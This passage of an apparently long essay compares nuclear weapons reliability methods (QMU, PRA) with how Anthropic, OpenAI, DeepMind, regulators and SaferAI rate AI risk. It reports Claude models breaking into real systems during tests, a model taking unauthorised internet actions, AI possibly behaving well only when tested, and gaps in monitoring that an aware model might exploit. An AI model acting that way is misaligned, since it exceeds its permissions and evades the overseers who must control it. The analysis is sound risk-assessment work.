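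Wallstrom proposed that assessors choose explicit probability distributions, calculate the reliability of the whole system, and repeat the calculation with several plausible distributions. Assessors may have no evidence for any particular distribution, but he argued that every method involves some assumption about the tails, even if its users never state it. He is right, but a calculated probability can also give false assurance. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that the laboratories' own calculations had treated every value in a chosen input range as equally likely. The shape of the results therefore depended on an assumption with no clear justification.

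Analysts can also calculate the highest failure probability compatible with what they know. *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) uses mathematical inequalities to do this. A simpler textbook inequality shows the idea. If analysts know only that the mean is 130 and the standard deviation is 7.5, the chance of a value of 100 or below cannot exceed 1/(1 + 4²), or about 5.9%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This limit is much higher than 3 in 100,000, and it still assumes that the analysts have the right mean and standard deviation, which is doubtful for a system that nobody can test.

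### A few bad weapons or a bad design

A ratio also does not show whether the uncertainty comes from differences between individual weapons or from ignorance about their shared design. The National Academies imagine two stockpiles that would both be called 90% reliable. In the first, one device in ten fails because of sloppy manufacturing. In the second, the devices are almost identical, and there is a 10% chance that all of them will fail. Using two devices from the first stockpile raises the chance of at least one success to 99%, but with the second it stays at 90% however many are used.

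Sandia's engineers insisted on separating uncertainty due to ignorance from normal variation between components. Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007), in *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, show that the same ratio of margin to uncertainty (U) can mean different things. If U is a firm limit on the assessors' ignorance, a ratio slightly above 1 implies that the component will work. If U is one standard deviation of normal variation, a ratio of 1 means that only 84% of components will work. Sandia can test many of its components, so it often has good data on this variation, while ignorance dominates assessments of the nuclear package. Sandia therefore decided to gain more experience before adopting the design laboratories' ratio as its standard measure.

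*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006), also from Sandia, adds that the ratio M/U does not show how assessors arrived at U or how much judgement went into it. The paper recommends that decision-makers see the separate sources of uncertainty and weigh the results alongside costs, politics and gaps in knowledge, so no value of the ratio would be enough by itself to certify a weapon.

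John Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition of risk as a set of scenarios, served on the National Academies committee. In *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, a personal appendix to the committee's report, he recommended a full PRA for each weapon system. The assessment would rank the causes of poor performance and base probability distributions on evidence instead of assuming bell curves.

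Garrick expected PRA to help most with safety, security, and what might happen to a weapon in storage or on the way to its target. The laboratories had decades of records from assembling, dismantling and repairing weapons that could supply data for it. People had said reactors had too little data for PRA until analysts began to use comparable maintenance records systematically. He did not think PRA could replace the laboratories' simulations, since it would need them to estimate how the nuclear package behaves.

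His proposal would also address a limitation that matters for AI. M/U can support a claim that failure is unlikely, but it doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause. A developer that wanted a loss distribution would still have to model the consequences.

### Warheads and frontier models

QMU depends on several kinds of evidence, and a frontier AI model lacks some of them.

The United States conducted nearly 1,200 nuclear tests, according to Eardley and colleagues. This is too few for confident statistics on any one function of any one weapon type, but it does show how often the experts were wrong. From informal conversations, Eardley and colleagues guessed that about 24 tests (2%) had unexpected results, and they suggested that a historian make a proper count. They compared this with the Space Shuttle, for which NASA had once put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100,000. The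 historical record of space launches might have suggested up to 10%, and the actual rate was 1% to 2%.

AI developers could keep a similar record by writing down what they expect before each evaluation, then counting the surprises, including any abilities that users discover after release. They can also run a model thousands of times, which no weapons laboratory could do with a warhead. But AI evaluations usually measure performance on tasks that stand in for real harm, whereas nuclear tests measured the explosion itself, and developers have no record of AI catastrophes to show how well the tasks predict one. Krueger also worried that an advanced AI might behave well because it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with a detonator.

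The laboratories have developed their simulation codes over 65 years and can compare them with data from past tests, but the codes leave out some physical processes and treat others crudely. Scientists adjust four numbers, called "knobs", to make the simulations match past results. A National Academies committee described these knobs together as the largest gap in scientists' understanding of a nuclear explosion. The committee also saw no clear way to tell how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment that nobody had done.

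AI developers are in a weaker position than nuclear weapons scientists. They can extrapolate test scores from smaller models to larger ones, but they have no equivalent of the laws of physics for calculating how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request.

The stockpile contains many copies of a few tested designs, so assessors mostly need to study what has changed. According to the National Academies, officials were concerned that repeated repairs would gradually take warheads further from the tested versions. The government proposed a replacement warhead related to tested designs but not identical to any of them. Its supporters hoped that larger margins would make up for the extra uncertainty. Congress denied the programme funding for 2008.

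A new frontier model is more like this untested replacement than like an old warhead. But the replacement's designers wanted to move further from failure, while AI developers usually want each model to be more capable than the last, which can bring it closer to a dangerous level of ability. Copies of a finished model have the advantage of being identical and not aging, although they also share any flaw. Users can also change what a model can do by giving it new tools or instructions.

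Engineers can inspect a warhead's components. For example, they can remove its firing system and measure whether it still delivers enough voltage. AI developers can read every number inside a model, but researchers can't yet trace most of a model's abilities to particular parts, let alone measure how close each part is to failing. Separate safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, are easier to test.

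### A margin below a capability threshold

An AI developer could still use the same calculation. Many AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs further safeguards. Here the model should stay *below* the threshold, so M is the threshold minus the model's measured ability.

Suppose experts decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 40%. M is 20 percentage points. The evaluators think chance variation could make the score too low by 3 points. Better tools or instructions might add 10 points, and the right threshold might be 12 points lower than the experts think. M/U depends on which of these errors the evaluators include and how they combine them:

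| Errors included | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation only | 3 | 6.7 |
| All three, combined by adding squares | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| All three, simply added | 25 | 0.8 |

A developer that reported only the first row would appear to have a huge margin. Running many more tasks might reduce the chance variation from 3 points to 1, but the ratio in the last row would rise only to about 0.9. The evaluators could raise it much further only by trying harder to bring out the model's abilities or by finding better evidence about which scores are dangerous.

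The 20 points are also harder to interpret than 50 volts. If the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than those the model can already do, a small improvement could take it from 40% to 60%. If they require a new skill, the same gap might take several years to close. Harm probably increases gradually with ability rather than jumping at 60%, so a model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. Harm also depends on who uses the model and which safeguards are in place. A threshold defined only in words, such as OpenAI's "Critical", has no measurable margin until someone chooses a test and a score to represent it.

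Margins may make more sense for safeguards, because evaluators can measure some of them in ordinary units. Suppose a developer requires a filter to withstand skilled attackers for at least 100 hours. If tests suggest that it would last 300 hours, with an uncertainty (U) of 150 hours, the margin (M) is 200 hours and M/U is about 1.3. But if one attacker publishes a method that works, the next may need only a few minutes. The developer would have to include that possibility in U, and a few tests in which the filter held would not show how likely such a publication was.

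## How do AI developers and regulators rate risk now?

AI developers mostly describe risk in words. They may rate a risk directly, as "low" or "very low", or name a level of ability and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both, and it publishes enough of its reasoning for outsiders to check it.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff can use. It rates four threats:

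| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation using it, for example by altering safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research in important fields and progress becomes dangerously fast | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
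| Better-resourced groups use AI to make new weapons that could be far deadlier than COVID-19 | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

None of these ratings comes with a probability. Anthropic does give a figure for severity, concentrating on sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for instance from 2% to 3%. But it doesn't state the starting chance or how likely the sabotage is, so a reader can't calculate the expected harm.

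To reach the sabotage rating, Anthropic first argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had no consistent dangerous goals and could not deceive its testers well enough to make their results worthless. It then examined eight ways sabotage could happen, considered how monitoring might stop each one, and made an overall judgement.

For each risk, it also describes both the marginal risk, which Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers, and the absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is large, because a fourth company selling a dangerous model adds little risk if three others already sell one.

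Anthropic's sabotage risk rating has changed slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both ratings were "very low", so only the wording after that showed the increase.

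In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that an AI acts in ways its developers would reject, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with permission to use the internet took a series of unauthorised actions there.

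Anthropic later attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures. Greater uncertainty could justify a higher rating because, as with the attack rates in the earlier example, giving more weight to a few bad possibilities raises the mean risk even if the median stays the same. But a one-word rating can't show whether Anthropic now thinks misalignment is more likely or is just less sure of its old estimate.

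thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's long commentary on the August report, says there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. He would call the overall misalignment risk at least "low" and perhaps "medium". Without definitions, he and Anthropic could disagree about the word while agreeing about the probability, or the other way round.

Anthropic also retroactively raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the chemical and biological weapons section of the August report. The same section discloses a gap in the company's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The February rating therefore covered a period when one of the safeguards was partly missing.

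### Multiplying "low" by "low"

The August report goes further than the February one by breaking misalignment risk into parts. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For misalignment that arises by accident and causes harm in one of the eight ways, it adds up three kinds:

- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists
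- unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations
- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations, which testers could plausibly miss

The expected harm from each kind is a product:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

This is close to how a probabilistic risk assessment works, since it separates the cause, the consequence and the safeguard. But Anthropic fills in the terms with words:

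| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low | Low |
| Unknown, many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, particular situations | Low, for probability and harm together | (as left) | Low |

Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low" on these claims, and then rates it "low" out of caution.

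Suppose "low" meant 1% to 10%. The product of two "low" terms would be between 0.01% and 1%, and the product of three would be between 0.0001% and 0.1%. Two "low" terms would then justify a "very low" rating if "very low" meant under 1%, but might not if it meant under 0.1%.

To multiply a "low" harm by a probability, the assessors also need to express the harm as an amount, such as a number of deaths. This matters most in the middle row, which has no rating for harm. If "very low" meant 0.1% to 1% and "somewhat low" meant 10% to 40%, a harm of a million deaths would give an expected toll of 100 to 4,000 deaths, and a harm of a billion deaths would give 100,000 to 4 million. Nobody would give both results the same rating, but the words in the table fit either one.

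Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Thezvi points out that the total risk must then be at least "low", because a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for the total. If Anthropic had used numbers, someone would probably have noticed the contradiction when adding them up.

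The terms also depend on one another. Much of the argument relies on the claim that Claude models have little ability to act against their developers in secret. If they were better at this, Anthropic's tests might miss the misalignment and its monitoring might miss the harm, just as losing the shared power supply would stop both pumps. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

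To see how much this could matter, suppose there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. All these figures are invented:

| | If the claim is true (90%) | If it is false (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that unknown misalignment exists | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Share of harm that safeguards miss | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Product | 0.01% | 4% | 0.41% |

Multiplying the two averages in the last column gives 0.1%. Calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives 0.41%, four times as high. Thezvi makes a similar objection without the numbers. He doubts that the company's checks would limit the harm from widespread, unknown misalignment, because those checks would already have failed.

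Anthropic could replace some of its verbal descriptions of risk with numerical estimates, because it measures parts of its monitoring. For example, one monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which common coding agents might do something consequential. If it detected half of the harmful actions it checked, each attempt would have a 12.5% chance of being caught, and a model that made ten independent attempts would be caught at least once about 74% of the time. These estimates would be more useful than "likely to be mitigated", and Anthropic could correct them with better data.

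The calculation would also show that the argument depends on at least some of the model's attempts being monitored. If all ten were unmonitored, the chance of catching it would be zero, and Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. In the tests with misconfigured internet access, models had an open connection 141,006 times, which Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI.

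It would be much harder to estimate the probability that a model has a kind of misalignment nobody has seen. Any figure would be largely a judgement, but "very low" is a judgement too, and it hides how much the assessors might disagree.

### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined how Anthropic had reached its February rating for automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

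Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent research ability that the tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 40% or at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

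Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressured them strongly. But following up only on worrying answers can bias a survey, because people who gave reassuring answers are not asked to reconsider.

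Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic that the statement was inaccurate, and prepared a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the report. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, which may have led them to give lower answers.

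METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had addressed only the most extreme version of the threat. Anthropic argued that the model could not *fully* automate research, but progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate a key field of research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and either an answer such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage. These changes would take little effort, but METR also doubts that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers estimated it poorly in its earlier experiments.

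The review also had limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. According to thezvi, the trust did not use this power for the August report.

By August, Anthropic had a more specific test, called CoBench, of whether AI could replace its researchers. It measures how often a model finds the cause of problems that staff solved in the past. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Its unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 is therefore about 22 percentage points short of the threshold, which is more informative than the survey result. But the difference between the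 two models is more than half that margin, and the margin is hard to interpret without an estimate of how wrong the 85% might be. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by what they can do. A model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm inside the company.

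In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and this rating determined which safeguards the company had to apply. The rating describes only what the model can do, so it does not measure how much those safeguards reduced the chance of severe harm.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". To set them, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the cyber level applies to a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, but the definition gives no figure for it.

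DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that safeguards can be ready in time. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The gap between the two serves as a margin, like the difference between a detonator's normal voltage and the voltage at which it fails. The right size depends on how much a model might improve before the next test and how much ability the current test might have missed.

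Ordinal levels like these avoid some of the trouble with Anthropic's ratings. Nobody needs to multiply "High" by "Critical", and it is easier for evaluators to test whether a model finds software flaws than to estimate how many criminals will use it. But the levels don't show how different dangers compare, such as whether a High biological risk is worse than a Critical cyber risk, or how much either risk falls when the company adds a filter.

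### What "cannot rule out" does

OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, before it designated the model as Critical, because it could not rule out that level of cyber ability. Anthropic had similarly applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the need.

The phrase shifts the burden of proof. One possible rule requires a developer to add safeguards once it has shown that a model is dangerous. The other requires them unless the developer has shown that the model is not dangerous. If evaluators have run a few inconclusive tests and think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, only the second rule requires safeguards at that point. In the terms of evidence theory, the first rule requires belief that the model is dangerous, while the second requires only plausibility.

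The rules also give developers different incentives to test well. If safeguards are required only when a model is proven dangerous, a company can avoid them by testing badly. Requiring them unless the model is proven safe gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because poor ones lead to more safeguards. In Astra's case, the extra evaluations confirmed the concern.

However, a "cannot rule out" standard still needs a numerical threshold. An evaluator can rule out almost nothing with certainty, so a literal reading would require every safeguard for every model. In practice, somebody decides what chance is small enough to ignore, and that threshold can be surprisingly lax. Anthropic's survey was meant to help rule a level of ability in or out, but its lowest answer covered any probability up to 50%.

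A sensible cut-off depends on the cost of the safeguards and the harm they would prevent. If safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent $2 billion of expected harm in a model that has the ability, they are worth adding when the chance that the model has it is above 1%. If they would prevent $200 million, the cut-off is 10%. A company that wrote down its cut-off in advance could not quietly change its standard when a model was due for release.

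Thezvi doubts that companies treat even their existing thresholds as binding. He expects Anthropic and others to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add safeguards if a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed one. This may often produce sensible decisions, but then outsiders can't predict them from the written rules.

### European and Californian rules

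The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, a signatory must develop scenarios and then model the pathways by which the harm could come about, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. It must also test the AI model and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It may continue to develop or supply the AI model only if it then decides that the risk is acceptable.

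These steps resemble the questions in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, but the Code does not require numbers. A company can express its estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix in words, a matrix with numerical ranges, or a probability distribution. The Code would therefore allow the format of Anthropic's "low" rating, although Anthropic would still have to defend the method behind it.

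The Code is stricter about acceptance. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They must also leave a safety margin for limitations and uncertainties in the tests, the safeguards and the sources of risk. Requiring a margin is the same idea as comparing M with U, but each company chooses the size of its margin, and the Code sets no common limit on the probability of harm.

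California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts numbers on severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
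- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The law requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose such a risk. It does not specify how probable an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". A 1 in 100 chance per year and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year could both qualify, or only the first, depending on how a reader interprets the word.

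Its definition also differs greatly from the companies' own:

| Source | What counts as severe or catastrophic | Stated limit on probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, for example | None |

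A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients could count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its Risk Reports and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. It could therefore rate catastrophic risk as "low" in a Risk Report even if the risk of a catastrophe under California's definition were considerably higher.

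### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that a company should first set a limit on risk, called a risk threshold, and derive its capability thresholds from it. In their example, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds directly address what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks very reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

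Here is how that might work for the invented hacking test, in which evaluators measure the share of tasks that a model completes. Suppose the company accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that criminals use its model to cause $1 billion of damage. Its analysts expect five groups to attempt this each year and estimate how often an attempt would succeed:

| Tasks the model completes | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of success per year, five attempts |
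|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The company should set its capability threshold at 50%. An evaluator can then apply it without estimating criminals' behaviour for every new model, but the analysts have to revisit the estimates. If 25 groups tried each year, even a model that completed 40% of the tasks would exceed the limit, with a yearly chance of about 0.25%.

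This approach moves the uncertainty from the release decision to an earlier calculation, when people have more time and less reason to reach a convenient answer. Outsiders can also dispute specific assumptions, such as the number of groups. A threshold chosen without a risk estimate depends on similar assumptions, but nobody has written them down.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that the thresholds should influence decisions more directly if risk estimates improve. A company that sets its own threshold decides how much risk other people will bear. Total risk is also hard to control when companies set different thresholds, since the most permissive company may release a model that the others would have held back.

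In February 2026, Anthropic proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, covering the same four threats as its Risk Reports. At each threshold, a developer would have to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic would prefer that independent bodies or governments judge these arguments. It does not promise to follow all the recommendations alone, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

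Common thresholds would be an improvement, but their wording is open to interpretation. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and they could differ as much over "significantly" and "strong" as they do over "low". Anthropic's most measurable threshold, for automated research, applies once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, most recently as version 3.4 in July, and thezvi reports that the threshold definitions had changed by the August report. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts.

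The AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, has called for quantitative thresholds instead. One of its reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked companies in December 2025 to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI below 1 in 100 million. Rasmussen's team gave about the same probability for a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people, and the Lewis group did not trust such figures even after three years of work on machines that engineers understood far better than AI. Russell's target is at least clear enough for a company to fail, but nobody can compare a rating of "low" with it.

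## What have quantified models of AI risk produced so far?

A few research groups have begun to estimate AI risks as probabilities and losses instead of using words like "low". Most of this work concerns hacking, because investigators have at least some records of past attacks.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed the most detailed method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

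1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the danger.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone could measure.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each score would change each factor.
6. Combine their answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

A cyberattack scenario has four factors:

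expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the researchers divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Experts estimate the chance of each step, assuming the previous one worked. The researchers assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply these probabilities too, as in an event tree.

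*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built in this way. The attackers range from an amateur, who diverts a company's invoice payments, to a government agency, which steals missile designs. Other scenarios include ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, and sabotage of electricity networks.

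### From a test score to an annual loss

In one scenario, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. They break in through a flaw in a web application, copy the companies' files, encrypt the originals, and demand ransoms averaging about $100,000.

The researchers first estimated how many such groups there would be without AI. They assumed that three large ransomware suppliers have 150 criminal customers each and five smaller ones have 50 each, for a total of 700. They assumed about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies this small (80 groups), 40% of the 80 both copy and encrypt files (32), and 29% of the 32 get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten.

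To estimate how many attacks a ten-person group attempts per year, the researchers first worked out that an average attack takes one person four or five days. After allowing for the difficulty of coordinating a team, they estimated that the group could manage about 150. Using figures on successful attacks, they got 350, and they settled on 200 as the most likely value. Broader statistics were of little use because they count different things. For example, one source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or more than 160,000 for each criminal involved, but that total probably includes automated scans and emails.

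| Factor, without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts per year. The low values for both factors give 75, and the high values give 20,000. This range may be too narrow, because the researchers varied the shares to get the limits of 1 and 40 groups but kept the total of 700 criminal customers fixed, although that total rests on assumptions about eight suppliers.

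The researchers then linked these factors to two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. For each task, experts estimated the relevant factors, assuming that the criminals had unrestricted use of an AI model that could complete that task.

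Here is how the calculation might continue. Only the first two figures in the "Without AI" column come from the study, and the other inputs are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
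| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $405 million | 4.05 times |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss quadruples.

In the real calculation, every estimate has a range. Each run of the simulation picks an expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. The result is a distribution of possible *expected* losses, which shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss but not how much losses vary between years. The calculation has the outer loop of the two-loop simulation described earlier, but not the inner one.

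Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses probably contribute a lot to expected harm, and that experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. They suggest modelling these losses separately.

### How far the experts disagreed

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, the small-company ransomware scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts followed a version of the Delphi method, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, led the discussion.

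The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about the chance of success at each step. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder.

Some experts also seemed more confident than their position in the group justified. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's might be expected to give wider ranges. The researchers calculated a correlation for each expert, which would be 1 if the ranges always widened with distance from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Each of the nine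 experts supplies a ninth of the simulation, so such slips can affect the result.

The average simulated loss was higher than at least three quarters of the individual results. As with the uncertain attack rate in the earlier example, a few very high values accounted for much of the expected loss.

### Language models as experts

Each expert had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone, with ranges and reasons, and the process took weeks or months. To produce the thousands of estimates for all nine models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

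On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the increase implied by the simulated experts' answers.

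The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did. This might reflect real consensus, or the five simulated experts may differ too little because the same language model played them all. The simulated experts sometimes expected an AI that could complete a harder task to be less helpful to criminals, although the researchers had told them it could also do all the easier ones. The people's estimates of total risk became more uncertain as the imagined AI grew more capable, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern.

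Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, also points out that asking language models how dangerous language models are is circular. More capable models might give biased answers, perhaps even strategically. The workshop participants still wanted to investigate the idea, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. A cautious use would be to run a first round with simulated experts, find the estimates that affect the result most, and ask human experts about those.

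### What the nine models showed

The other eight models use only simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, although one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers ran each model at two levels of AI ability. The first matched the best scores available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI system completed 12.5% of BountyBench. The second assumed an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks.

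At the first level, expected losses were higher with AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so this is weaker evidence that AI increases losses. The largest increase was in the invoice fraud scenario, where the simulated experts predicted that AI would help criminals research their victims and write convincing emails. But neither set of tests measures persuasion, so this estimate is based on scores for different skills.

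Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was an artefact of the method. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

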